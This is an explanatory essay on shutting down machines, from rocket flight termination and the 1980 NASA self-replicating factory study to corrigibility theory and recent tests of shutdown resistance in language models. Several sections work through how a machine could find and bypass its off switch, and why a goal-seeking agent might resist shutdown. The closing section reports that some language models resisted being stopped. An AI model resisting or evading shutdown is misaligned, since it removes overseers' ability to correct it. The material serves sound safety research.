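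Safety may have contributed indirectly. Chladek and Craver write that many of the requirements greatly influenced the arm's cost and schedule, but those requirements included ambitious performance targets as well as safety protections. According to *Space flight manipulator technologies and requirements for the NASA Flight Telerobotic Servicer*, NASA later finished and tested one arm that could have qualified for flight.

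### The officer who destroys the rocket

The clearest case of a person whose job is to disable a machine is the range safety officer at a rocket launch. Rockets carry explosive charges, and under the older system the officer tracked each launch from the ground and sent a destruct command if the rocket left its path and threatened people. When Challenger broke apart in January 1986, its two solid-fuel boosters flew on out of control, and the range safety officer destroyed them a little over half a minute later.

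The officer has the authority and a radio channel to destroy the rocket, and the rocket's computer plays no part in the decision. The hard part is knowing when to act. Mobility Engineering's *A Better Backup Plan for the Unthinkable*, an article about one company's automatic units, reports that the officer has about 2.5 seconds to interpret the data and decide. A rocket moving at one kilometre per second covers 2.5 kilometres in that time. The officer may let the rocket reach a town by waiting too long, or destroy a good rocket and its cargo by acting on a misleading reading.

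American ranges have now moved this decision into the rocket. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *SpaceX Launch Pioneered Autonomous Termination System* (2017) reports that a Falcon 9 made the first launch with an autonomous system on 19 February 2017. The system compares the rocket's measured flight with rules people wrote beforehand and fires the charges if the rocket breaks them. Space launches from the Eastern Range in Florida and the Western Range in California had to switch to autonomous systems by 1 October 2025, according to Vandenberg Space Force Base's *Flight Termination System*.

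The official reasons for adopting autonomous flight termination are resilience, lower costs and the demand for more launches. They have more to do with running a busy range than with the speed of human judgment. NASA's *Considerations for Using Autonomous Flight Termination Software in Crewed Launch Vehicles* (2024) explains that the new systems replace ground equipment as well as staff. An onboard system also does not depend on a radio command reaching the rocket.

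People still decide what counts as a dangerous flight, but they do it before launch, when they have time to test the rules and argue about them. Nobody on the ground is then responsible for recognising a situation that the rules left out. Chuck Loftin, who managed NASA's range safety programme, recognised that the change made software part of the safety system. "The community is getting away from 'man-in-the-loop' type systems," he said in NASA's *Range Safety Group Sets Sights on Autonomous Flight Systems Policy* (2016).

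Even when the decision to destroy a rocket is correct, the charges can also fail to break it up promptly. On the first full flight of SpaceX's Starship, in April 2023, the autonomous system fired the charges, but by Elon Musk's account the rocket tumbled for about 40 more seconds before it broke up.

If a flight termination system fires by mistake with astronauts aboard, it could kill them. In a technical bulletin on explosive systems, NASA (2023) calls flight termination "fail-destruct" because its final action is to destroy the vehicle, and warns that an accidental firing could keep the crew from escaping. NASA therefore requires the system to tolerate two faults, as the 1980 rules did for catastrophic hazards in the Shuttle's cargo. It also certifies each crewed flight separately, because the ranges' own requirements are meant to protect the public.

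### Present rules for robots on Earth

A new edition of ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, replaced the 2011 version in February 2025. The standard is voluntary, so it has no legal date of application, but customers and regulators often rely on it. It distinguishes an emergency stop, which a person presses, from a protective stop, which a safeguard can trigger, for example when someone walks through a light beam. The new edition is more explicit about how reliable these functions must be. It also covers cybersecurity where that affects safety, because an intruder who changed a robot's settings might disable its stops.

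The European Union's Machinery Regulation binds manufacturers who sell machines in the EU. The EU adopted it in June 2023, and it replaces a 2006 directive from 20 January 2027. Under its general rules for control systems, nothing may prevent a machine from stopping once someone has given the order. This is close to a legal requirement that a machine be unable to refuse a stop command.

For autonomous mobile machines, such as driverless farm vehicles, the Regulation requires a *supervisory function* where relevant. The supervisor does not have to watch continuously. The machine must send enough information for the supervisor to understand its movements, and must warn the supervisor when a present or approaching danger requires intervention. The supervisor may use the function only to stop or start the machine remotely, or to move it to a safe position and a safe state. These orders are available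 only when the supervisor can see the working area, directly or through cameras, and the machine's protective devices are operating.

The Regulation thus covers the disabler's channel and much of the knowledge the disabler needs, but it leaves employers to decide who may press the button and whether that person will be penalized for stopping work unnecessarily. It also forbids the machine from operating while the supervisory function is inactive. This restriction is reasonable for a tractor in a field because it keeps a person able to stop the machine, but under the same rule a Mars rover would have to park whenever its link to Earth was down.

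## The 1980 NASA study of machines that could not be unplugged

In the summer of 1980, a group of engineers and university teachers worked out how NASA might build a factory on the Moon that made copies of itself. The factory would run for years with little human attention, and each copy could build more. The group therefore considered how people could limit the number of factories and shut them down, and what kind of machine might be able to prevent a shutdown.

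NASA and the American Society for Engineering Education sponsored the ten-week study at the University of Santa Clara in California. Its two directors, Long and Healy (1980), report in their technical summary, *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, that 18 educators and 15 NASA engineers took part. The participants planned four imaginary missions that would need a great deal of machine intelligence: a system for observing the Earth, an explorer for Saturn's moon Titan, a factory in Earth orbit and the self-copying factory on the Moon.

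### A call for more independent machines

NASA had just received strong advice to make its machines more independent. According to Freitas and Merkle's *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), officials suspected the agency was not making full use of recent computer science, and in 1977 they had a study group set up to investigate. The astronomer Carl Sagan chaired the group, and its members included Sheridan and the artificial intelligence pioneer Marvin Minsky.

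NASA's *Machine Intelligence and Robotics* (1979), the group's summary, concluded that the agency was 5 to 15 years behind the leading edge of computing. An appendix estimated that a Mars rover would operate only 4 percent of the time under move-and-wait control, but at least 80 percent with adequate robot technology. The group expected machines to take over more and more elementary decisions while people continued to make the high-level ones.

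Sagan's group said much less about losing control of such machines. It recommended that, if NASA came to lead federal research in computing, the agency should study the long-term effects of machine intelligence on individuals and society. The full report, NASA's *Machine Intelligence and Robotics* (1980), discusses social impact under three headings: alienation at work, unemployment, and resources and the environment. All three concern the effects of machines that work as intended, while the Santa Clara team that planned the lunar factory also had to consider what might happen if machines failed to work as intended.

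### Why a factory would copy itself

*Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), the final report of the Santa Clara study, came out two years later and gives the reasons for building a factory that reproduces. Workers on the Moon would be expensive and in danger, so the factory should run without them. But it would eventually wear out or exhaust the minerals around it, and a construction crew would have to go there to replace it. A factory that could build its own successor would avoid most of these trips.

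The team proposed to land a 100-ton "seed" that would take its materials from the lunar soil. Freitas and Merkle describe a design in which the seed, either by remote control or on its own, unpacks itself and grows to a size engineers have fixed in advance. The finished factory could make its own mass in similar machinery in one year.

The mathematician John von Neumann had worked out the logic of self-copying machines decades earlier. In one of his models, a machine carrying a tape of instructions moves through a "sea" of spare parts. It picks up parts, tests whether each is the right one, and joins them until it has built a second machine. Then it copies its tape into the new machine and switches it on. The tape matters for control because copying it passes on any limits a designer has written there, along with any mistakes.

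The lunar factories would find their own materials, repair themselves and decide when to build copies. Freitas and Gilbreath add that the factories would have to "resist corrupting signals and commands" from inside and outside the system. This requirement is hard to reconcile with human control, since a genuine shutdown order also comes from outside. A secret code could mark the genuine order, but a fault in the program that checks the code might lock out the people who sent the order.

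### Five ways to limit the factories

The team's simplest control was a counter in the instructions. Each factory gives its copies a count one lower than its own, and a factory that receives a count of zero makes no copies. If every factory makes *r* copies and the line runs for *g* generations, the total number of factories, including the original, is

*N* = (*r*ᵍ⁺¹ − 1) / (*r* − 1)

With two copies each for ten generations, this gives 2¹¹ − 1, or 2,047 factories.

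An error in one digit of the counter can greatly change how many factories are built. A computer might store the number ten as 01010. If a fault in the original factory turned the first digit into a 1, the counter would read 26, and the line would end after about 134 million factories.

Other errors might remove the limit altogether. To get from one factory to 2,047, the system has to copy the instructions 2,046 times. If each copying has a chance *e* of producing a counter that never runs out, the chance that this happens at least once is

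1 − (1 − *e*)²⁰⁴⁶

| Chance of such an error in one copying | Chance of at least one runaway factory |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 87% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 18% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.2% |

A single faulty factory is enough to cause runaway growth, because its copies inherit the fault. The factory and its descendants would number 2,047 after ten generations and about 2.1 million after twenty, and the total would still be growing.

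Checking each copy against the original would cut the 87 percent in the table to 0.2 percent if the check missed only one error in a thousand. But the team expected factories to adapt their copies to new surroundings and the main program to grow longer with each generation, so a difference from the original would not always be a mistake. Designers would therefore have to keep the counter and the check in a part of the program that never changes. The team also thought runaway growth unlikely at first, since engineers might struggle just to keep the factories copying on schedule.

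The remote signal was a more direct control. People on Earth could use a special radio channel to cut the main power of one factory, a group of them or all of them. The team expected this to be fairly easy because a factory distributes its power from a few central sources, whereas every cell of a living thing produces its own energy. The 1.3-second delay would hardly matter because a factory takes a year to copy itself.

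A counter and a power switch back each other up only if their failures are unrelated, as with NASA's inhibits. Reproduction also multiplies early faults. If one of the first two copies had a faulty receiver and passed the fault on, 1,023 of the 2,047 factories would not respond to the signal.

A seller could instead supply factories that cannot reproduce, which the report calls "mules", by leaving out some vital program or process. The reason was commercial, since it was unclear who would own the offspring if one country leased a factory from another and it multiplied. However, the team expected a black market in "bootstrap kits" that restored the missing function, and did not see how any government or company could hold back the technology for long. Leaving out a part that the factory cannot make would probably work better than leaving out a program, because anyone with a copy of the program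 could send it by radio.

The team worried more about small self-copying machines, with masses of 100 to 10,000 kilograms, because a large population of them might be almost physically impossible to control. One remedy was to release predator machines, which would take the others apart and store the pieces. The team argued that a steady supply of predators could control an exponentially growing population if they destroyed machines much faster than the machines reproduced.

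Predator machines could control the population only if people deployed them early enough. Suppose there are 2,000 machines, each making one copy a year, and a predator can dismantle one machine a week. About 39 predators would keep the population steady. If people waited a year, there would be 4,000 machines, and keeping that number steady would take about 77 predators. People would also need a way to stop the predators, which the team acknowledged would themselves require careful control.

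Machines could also respond to crowding by ceasing to reproduce, switching themselves off, reporting to a central plant for disassembly or even fighting one another. People would then not have to notice the problem and send a command. But a machine with a broken crowding sensor would go on reproducing after the others had stopped. Its kind could come to dominate the population, as the report says may happen when a machine neglects its work to make more copies and so leaves more descendants than its neighbours.

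### Why rules inside the machine might not hold

These controls work only while they stay in place, and a machine clever enough to repair itself might be able to remove them. The team considered whether designers could prevent this by building rules of conduct into the machine, starting with the three laws Isaac Asimov gave the robots in his science fiction. Under these laws, a robot may not injure a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law, and it must protect itself unless doing so conflicts with either of the other two.

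Freitas and Gilbreath call the laws an excellent statement of what people need, but say they do not explain how to achieve it. Someone who takes orders literally and is told to drive a bulldozer into a parking lot will do it even if the lot is full of cars. The team concluded that a robot would need common sense, intelligence and consciousness to follow the laws. It warned that the outcome could be catastrophic if consciousness arose in computers before common sense and intelligence. The report gives little support for requiring consciousness. A light beam that halts a factory press protects people without any of the three, although only from one hazard.

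The more convincing argument is that a machine that survives and reproduces in an unpredictable place must probably be able to rewrite some of its own programs, so it might program its way around a rule. Putting the rule in permanent hardware might not help, because clever software can sometimes get around hardware. The machine could also rewire itself, since it would be good at handling parts and would have to understand what its components did in order to repair them.

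The team considered two ways to hide the rule. Designers might spread the rule so widely through the machine that the machine could never examine all of it at once, or leave it out of the machine's stored description of itself. Richard Laing, who worked on the lunar factory, had already shown that a machine could in theory reproduce with almost no stored description, by inspecting and copying its own structure. The team therefore doubted that either method would work.

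This argument shows that a sufficiently capable machine could remove a rule, but not that it would have a reason to, a question later theorists took up in detail. The team did not think the problem hopeless. People cannot guarantee one another's good behaviour either, and the team thought machines could learn right from wrong and would probably keep to a moral standard more faithfully than people do.

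### Two questions about the plug

The team gave two reasons to doubt the common reassurance that people could always pull the plug. First, people come to depend on their machines and institutions, so unplugging them may do more harm than leaving them on. Could Americans in 1980 have unplugged all their computers, or the Social Security Administration? Second, a machine might learn to stop people from pulling its plug, much as people learn to defend themselves against one another. The team wanted to know whether people could keep ultimate control over intelligent machines, and did not assume that they should.

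The 1980 NASA study asked whether a designer could give a self-copying factory a mechanism that let someone outside interrupt it, and that the factory could not bypass by reprogramming or rebuilding itself. It then rephrased this as whether it is impossible to build a machine that nobody can unplug. The study treated these two different questions as the same.

Let *S*(*m*) mean that people can always stop machine *m*. The original version asks whether at least one such machine can exist, and the rephrased version asks whether every possible machine is like this:

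Original: ∃*m* *S*(*m*)

Rephrased: ∀*m* *S*(*m*)

A careful space agency would need only one factory design that it could always stop. But one such design would not show that all designs can be stopped, and protecting everyone from factories that careless people might build would require every possible design to be stoppable.

Even the original version has an easy answer for simple machines. A factory that cannot change its programs or its wiring cannot get around an ordinary power switch. The question is harder for more capable machines, so the team then looked for the "least sophisticated machine system" that could discover and get around a disabling mechanism inside it. The report describes such a machine as having "theoretical unpluggability", by which the team meant that people could not unplug it, although the phrase suggests the opposite.

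### The four capabilities

The team reached no firm answer but concluded that the simplest such machine would need at least four capabilities. Freitas and Gilbreath credit the list to a personal communication from Jerry Gravander, who taught in the humanities department at Clarkson College of Technology and had worked on the Titan mission.

Suppose a lunar factory gets its power through a relay, and a radio receiver opens the relay when a signal arrives from Earth. The table shows how the factory might use each capability to defeat the switch.

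| Capability | What the factory would do with it |
|---|---|
| Forming new concepts | Work out from neighbouring shutdowns that some radio signals cut off power |
| Self-inspection | Trace its own wiring and find the receiver and relay |
| Automatic programming | Write a program that directs a repair arm to the relay |
| Reconfiguration | Use the arm to run a wire around the relay |

Forming concepts is harder than sorting things into known categories. Long and Healy give the example of the Titan explorer, which could not rely on categories from Earth and would have to invent new ones for what it found. The lunar factory would likewise have to form the concept of a plug if nobody had told it that it had one. With *automatic programming*, a person or the machine itself could describe a desired result, and the computer would write the program. Reconfiguration mattered most if the plug was in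 the hardware.

The report calls these capabilities necessary and says that a machine lacking any one of them "probably" could not work out how to prevent its own deactivation. It leaves open whether all four would be sufficient, and calls this an urgent subject for research. They clearly would not always be sufficient, since a factory with all four could still fail if the relay were out of its arm's reach or if people cut the power before it had finished.

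### Can a machine do without them?

A mechanical fault can make a machine impossible to stop from outside, without any reasoning by the machine. If the contacts of a relay weld together, the relay no longer opens, and the person who sends the stop signal loses control. This example doesn't contradict Gravander's list, because the team asked about machines that discover the stopping mechanism and get around it.

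Reproduction makes such accidents more serious. If a copying error leaves one of 1,000 factories with a receiver that cannot detect the shutdown signal, the signal will stop only the other 999. The remaining factory will keep making copies with the same faulty receiver. If each factory makes two copies, the Moon will have 2,047 working factories after ten generations, and the signal will stop none of them. The shutdown selects for resistance, much as an antibiotic leaves behind the bacteria it cannot kill. This can happen even if none of the factories has a concept of a plug or can inspect itself.

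Trial and error is a harder case for the list because it comes closer to discovery. A program might change its own settings at random and keep any change that was followed by longer running times. If a change disabled the receiver, the program would keep that change. It would then have bypassed the mechanism without any concept of its purpose and without examining its own structure.

Outside help can also replace some of the capabilities. A person who sold a kit to make a mule fertile could sell another to bypass its power switch, and the factory would only have to follow the instructions. A program that copies itself from computer to computer needs even less capability, because unplugging one computer stops only the copy running on it.

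The list of four capabilities is most plausible for a machine that has to find and defeat an unknown hardware switch by reasoning, without luck or help. It is a poor safety test because a machine can lack all four and still be impossible to stop.

AI systems of 2026 show the four capabilities to different degrees. They routinely write programs, and their work in mathematics and science shows that they can form new concepts and hypotheses. They can inspect themselves only in part. An AI agent with permission can read the files, settings and logs of the computer it runs on, but it has a limited ability to explain how its own neural network works. Agents can also reconfigure software they have access to, but they mostly cannot rebuild their own hardware. This hardware limit is less reassuring than it would have been for a lunar factory, because the mechanism for stopping an AI agent is often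 software.

### Three layers of control

Georg von Tiesenhausen, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center who had worked on the lunar factory, later described how the factories might manage themselves. His *Management and Control of Self-Replicating Systems* (1982) divides the job among three layers.

| Layer | What it does | Where it is |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Compares the factory's condition with a stored model and corrects any departure from it | Every factory |
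| External | Responds to the surroundings with stored programs and disregards weak signals | Every factory |
| Intelligent | Learns, reasons and makes decisions in situations that nobody programmed | Optional, and only in the control of whole groups of factories |

The intelligent layer has no access to the autonomous layer and may only coordinate or strengthen what the external layer does. Von Tiesenhausen wanted to keep the intelligent layer from interfering with the activities that keep a factory running. The same barrier could protect a shutdown mechanism. If designers put the radio receiver under the autonomous layer's control, the intelligent layer could not reprogram the receiver. The intelligent layer might still affect the factory's machinery indirectly, because the barrier only separates programs and would not prevent a repair arm from cutting a wire.

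The design also deals with copying errors. The first factory keeps the master plan and the supervisory programs, and gives its copies only the programs they need. The controls for a group of factories stop its growth at the planned capacity and reprogram any factory whose instructions have changed by mistake, in effect taking over part of the supervisor's job. This would catch many errors that a counter alone would miss, but a mistake in the first factory's master plan could affect all the others.

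Other features of the design might hinder a human shutdown. The autonomous layer must keep its factory fully working in all foreseeable circumstances, and this task normally overrides any other. The layer also manages back-up power, so if someone on Earth cut the main power, it might treat the loss as a fault and switch to the back-up supply. The factory would then have prevented its own shutdown just by working as designed, without any of Gravander's four capabilities.

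The external layer could cause a similar problem. In an extreme situation, it raises its threshold for every other signal until it has finished responding, so a stop command might have no effect just when people most wanted to send one. Engineers could exempt stop commands from both rules, but they would have to plan for this before the first factory made a copy of itself.

Von Tiesenhausen's paper ends with a list of questions that needed more work. The last concerns how far people would intervene in the factories' operation, at what points and in what form.

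## Whether a goal-seeking machine will accept being stopped

To get around its off switch, a machine would need both the ability and a reason. The four capabilities that Gravander listed in 1980 might give it the ability. It would have a reason if its calculations favoured preventing a stop, as they might for a program that would score better if nobody could stop it. The machine would not need any feelings about its own survival.

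Stop circuits and inhibits limit a machine's ability to resist being stopped. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) also wanted to remove the machine's reason to resist. They thought it "unwise to build a system that wants to resist its creators but cannot", because a very intelligent machine might find a gap in barriers that looked solid to its designers.

### Turing and Wiener

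*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes a 1951 radio talk in which the mathematician Alan Turing considered machines that think more intelligently than people. Turing thought that humanity should feel greatly humbled even if people could keep such machines subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments". The remark leaves open whether people could always turn off the power.

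Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) about machines that act so fast and so irrevocably that people lack the information to intervene before the action is complete. He argued that the people who start such a machine should be sure that its purpose is the one they want. He compared the danger to the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted broom carries water until it nearly drowns him.

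The broom in "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" keeps going without resisting anyone, as the DART spacecraft did when its controllers had no way to send it a command. Later theorists also worried that a machine with the wrong purpose might act to keep itself running.

### From a goal to resistance

A machine might protect itself even though nobody gave it a survival instinct, because staying in operation helps with almost any goal. Stephen Omohundro developed this argument in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) repeats the computer scientist Stuart Russell's short version: "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." The argument needs five premises.

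1. The machine chooses the action that it expects to achieve most of its goal.
2. A stop would leave part of the goal unachieved.
3. The machine can foresee a stop and knows of an action that would make one less likely.
4. That action costs less than it saves on average.
5. Nothing else in the machine's goals weighs against the action.

Suppose a rover's only goal is to collect rocks, and it expects to collect 20 if it keeps running. There is a 10 percent chance that someone will stop it before it collects any, so it can expect 18 on average if it leaves its radio receiver alone. Disconnecting the receiver would prevent the stop but take as long as collecting one rock, so the rover would be sure of collecting 19. A rover that fits all five premises would disconnect the receiver. If the chance of a stop were only 2 percent, it could expect 19.6 rocks by leaving the receiver alone, which is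 more than 19, so the fourth premise would fail.

The argument also assumes that a machine plans for its own future, and many machines do not. A gripper that closes until a gauge reads the right force has a goal of a sort, but no model of a future in which someone has switched it off. Soares and colleagues accept this, and note that programmers can easily make a simple agent shut down at the press of a button. The difficulty starts when an agent can consider options such as disabling its shutdown code or persuading its programmers not to press the button. The argument therefore applies only to machines that can plan in this way, but it will cover more machines as AI agents get better at planning.

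The fifth premise can also be challenged. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) points out that a machine may have many goals, including respect for what people want, and that these may outweigh the advantage of staying on. Many goals would also suffer in a catastrophe, so a machine that might ignore a stop order during harmless work might still obey one when carrying on would be disastrous. Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) concludes that the leading defences of the argument do not establish a version strong enough to show that power-seeking AI threatens humanity's existence.

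Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to show in 2023 that training could easily produce a machine that avoids shutdown. They considered a machine in a situation unlike any in its training, where it can shut down or move to states that it can keep returning to. They assumed that every goal consistent with good performance in training was equally likely. Swapping the value of shutdown with that of one of the other states turns any goal that favours shutdown into an equally likely goal that favours staying on, provided the machine gives enough weight to the distant future. With nine of these other states, at most about one goal in ten would favour shutdown.

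Thorstad rejects the assumption that all these goals are equally likely. Someone who has learned not to steal a garden snake will probably not steal an albino snake, even if they have never seen one. Similarly, a machine that has learned to obey stop orders in some situations will probably obey them in similar ones. This is a good reason to doubt the calculation, but it also means that a machine's behaviour depends on whether its training included stop orders.

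### The off-switch game

The rover that collects rocks has a fully specified goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied a robot that tries to do what is best for a person but is uncertain what that is.

The game has two players, a human and a robot. The robot is considering an action whose value to the human is *U*. In the simplest version, the human knows *U*, while the robot knows only how likely each value is. The robot moves first. It can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either allows the action or switches the robot off. Both players receive the same payoff, so one table covers both.

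| Robot's move | Human allows the action | Human presses the off switch |
|---|---|---|
| Acts at once | *U* | *U*, because the robot has bypassed the switch |
| Proposes the action and waits | *U* | 0 |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 |

A rational human allows the action if *U* is positive and presses the switch if it is negative. Waiting is therefore worth *U* or 0, whichever is larger, which mathematicians write as max(*U*, 0). If E stands for the average over everything the robot thinks possible, then

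E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0)

The left side is the value of waiting, and the right side is the value of the better option the robot could choose without the human. Waiting is never worse, because the human can choose differently in good and bad cases, while the robot must make one choice for all of them.

Suppose a rover calculates a 0.7 probability that crossing a slope is worth +10 to its supervisor and a 0.3 probability that it is worth −20. Crossing at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20, or 1. If the rover waits, the supervisor allows the good crossing and prevents the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.7 × 10, or 7. The difference of 6 is the average loss that the supervisor prevents.

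The rover benefits from its off switch because the supervisor's decision gives it information about *U*. If the switch operated at random, waiting would never be better than both of the other moves.

People also make mistakes. If the supervisor makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, in good and bad cases alike, waiting is worth

0.7 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.3 × 20 × *e* = 7 − 13*e*

Waiting is still better than crossing at once if *e* is below 6/13, about 46 percent. The rover should therefore wait even for a rather unreliable supervisor, but this limit falls quickly as the rover becomes more confident.

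| Rover's probability that crossing is good | Value of crossing at once | Value of waiting | Error rate above which it should not wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1 | 7 − 13*e* | 46% |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 − 11*e* | 18% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1*e* | 2% |
| 1 | 10 | 10 − 10*e* | 0% |

In the last row, the rover is certain that crossing is good. The supervisor can't tell it anything new, so any chance that the supervisor will stop it by mistake is a reason to bypass the switch. The rover has the same reason if it is certain but wrong, so its reason to disable the switch can be strongest when the supervisor most needs to use it.

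Sometimes a machine should not defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to offer the child an off switch. They also modelled people who make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, and found the same trade-off between the machine's uncertainty and the person's errors. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the solution to any pattern of belief and human error.

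Designers cannot solve the problem by making a machine as uncertain as possible. Such a machine would defer more readily but be worse at picking useful actions to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss grew when the machine had more actions to choose from.

The game leaves out the losses that delay would cause on Mars. If waiting for an answer reduces the rover's payoff by *k*, then waiting is worth 7 − 13*e* − *k*. Even with a perfect supervisor, the rover should cross at once if *k* is more than 6. A machine that serves its supervisor well may therefore have a reason to act without permission when signals take a long time.

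In the game, the human is also the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source might disable its switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) discusses Ryan Carey's point that a robot that starts with the wrong beliefs about a person's values or rationality may resist correction, even if its designers built it to defer.

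*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows, according to *The Oversight Game* (2025), that even a robot with the right goals can resist shutdown when it and its supervisor have different information. For example, a rover might have measured the soil and found it firm, while its supervisor has only an old picture in which the slope looks dangerous. If the rover cannot send its measurement, it may serve the supervisor better by ignoring the order to stop. This is a serious limitation for supervision over a slow link.

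### Safe interruptibility

A machine can learn to avoid being stopped without planning to. In *reinforcement learning*, a robot learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong imagine a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. Half the time it rains, and a person has to shut the robot down outside and carry it in, so it earns nothing. A trip outside is therefore worth 0.5 on average, less than sorting, and the robot learns to stay indoors, even though its owner wanted the boxes from outside and didn't mean the rescues to change the job.

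Orseau and Armstrong propose treating an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's own behaviour, separate from the task it is learning. A robot is *safely interruptible* if, despite repeated interruptions, it eventually learns to behave as well as it would if nobody were going to interrupt it again. Such a robot does not learn to avoid or seek interruptions.

Some learning methods already have this property. *Q-learning* estimates the value of an action by adding its immediate reward to the value of the best action available next. *Sarsa*, a similar method, uses the value of the action the robot actually takes next. Suppose the best action in the warehouse yard is worth 1, but a person forces the robot to take one worth 0. Q-learning still uses 1 as the value of the next step, but Sarsa uses 0, so a robot trained with Sarsa gradually learns to avoid the yard. Orseau and Armstrong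 corrected Sarsa by making it use the action the robot would have chosen without the interruption.

Their proofs require the stop button to fail occasionally. A robot that always stops at the same place never learns what lies beyond it, so the probability that a press works has to start below 1 and rise towards it. In one permitted schedule for Q-learning, the probability is

*θ* = 1 − *c* / √*n*

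where *n* is the number of times the robot has been in that situation and *c* is a constant of at most 1. If *c* is 1, a press works 90 percent of the time on the hundredth visit and 99 percent on the ten-thousandth. Designers can choose a much smaller *c*, but the probability never quite reaches 1. An engineer would not accept this in an emergency stop, which has to work from the first day.

Orseau and Armstrong did not establish whether *policy search* methods, which adjust a machine's behaviour directly, could easily be given the same property. This gap matters because developers often use such methods to train language models. They also did not solve the problem of scheduled interruptions. If a robot shuts down at two o'clock every night, its owner will want it to put down its load beforehand, but a robot that acts as if it will never be interrupted has no reason to prepare.

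### Corrigibility

Safe interruptibility concerns what a machine learns from being stopped. Soares and colleagues wanted a machine that would also cooperate with future corrections, which they called *corrigible*. Such a machine must tolerate, and preferably help with, its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off, and it must not deceive or manipulate them. It should repair a broken shutdown button, or at least report the fault. It must also preserve the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes itself or builds other machines.

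For a machine with a shutdown button, they turned this into five conditions on its goal:

1. The machine has an incentive to shut down when someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent a press.
3. It has no incentive to cause one.
4. It has an incentive to build other machines only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

The obvious design gives the machine its normal goal until someone presses the shutdown button and then rewards it for shutting down, but the right reward is hard to choose. Suppose a rover expects 20 points from its work. If shutting down is worth only 5, the rover has a reason to prevent the press. If it is worth 30, the rover has a reason to cause one, perhaps by behaving so dangerously that its supervisor has to press the button.

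A method called *utility indifference* sets the reward so that the machine expects the same total whether or not someone presses the stop button, so it will not give up any reward to make a press more or less likely. But Soares and colleagues found that the version they studied fails in other ways.

Utility indifference compensates a machine for anything it loses in a shutdown, so a machine writing software for construction equipment has no reason to spend an extra minute making the equipment obey stop commands. A factory on the Moon with such a goal might leave the shutdown receiver out of its copies to save a little metal.

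The method can also reward a machine for pressing its own button. In one example, the machine receives a reward of 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so its expected reward from watching the toss is 5. It could instead build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, when the reward is 10. The method gives the same reward after a press, so the machine's expected reward becomes 10 whichever way the coin lands. This gives it a reason to build the arm, even though the arm cannot change how the coin lands.

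Even a machine that accepts a shutdown needs a specification of what shutting down involves. If it is constructing a building, halting all the heavy machinery at once could endanger people nearby, while taking everything apart safely might require it to keep running for days. An astronaut has a similar problem when stopping a robotic arm that is holding a satellite.

Soares and colleagues also doubted that uncertainty about its goal would make a machine corrigible. They imagined a machine that must maximise people's inner satisfaction but is uncertain what produces it. The machine would try to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, but would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people. It is uncertain only about details, and the mistake is in its instructions for resolving that uncertainty. This is a strong objection to relying on the off-switch game alone, because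 the game assumes that the robot correctly understands what a press of the switch means.

### Later proposals

Elliott Thornley proved in 2024 that, under six assumptions, an agent will prevent a shutdown whenever it expects to prefer the result of staying on. One assumption is that the agent cares only about outcomes and not about whether it has tampered with the shutdown button. Thorstad replies that a person's request to stop is evidence that carrying on may be harmful, and that an agent that respects people's wishes would care about ignoring it. Thorstad's dog, for example, would rather eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when told to. The theorem still applies to an agent that gives no weight to such requests, so whether a machine will accept being stopped depends largely on whether training produces agents that do.

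Thornley has also proposed agents that have preferences only between futures of the same length. Such an agent does not prefer a longer future to a shorter one, so it has no reason to delay its shutdown. Carissa Cullen, Thornley and others trained agents to choose at random between short and long versions of simple grid games while collecting nearly as many coins as possible in each. Thorstad objects that this can waste a great deal of value. If a short game yields 1 coin and a long one yields 100, an agent that chooses each half the time averages 50.5 coins.

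Another proposal, by Aran Nayebi, ranks goals in strict order, so that no gain on a lower goal can make up for a loss on a higher one. *The Oversight Game* reports that this approach provably meets criteria for corrigibility without making the machine uncertain about what people want. Even so, *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) found that researchers had made little progress since 2015 in defining goals that were both useful and corrigible.

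### Present language models

In tests published in 2025 and 2026, such as Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues' *ShutdownMod* (2026) and Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, language models often complied with shutdown, but some sometimes resisted it, including when running a robot. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* attributes such resistance to unclear wording, because a model it examined was trying to finish what it took to be its main task and stopped resisting when the instructions gave shutdown priority. But Palisade Research found that explicit instructions reduced resistance without eliminating it.

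If a machine fails to stop because it misunderstood, a developer can fix the problem with a better instruction, but may have to retrain a model that gives its task too much weight. The difference matters less to an operator who needs the machine to stop now. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) concludes that a stop signal works reliably on a running agent only when something outside the agent enforces it, as an independent stop circuit does for a factory robot.

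## Whether the power to stop a robot keeps a person in charge

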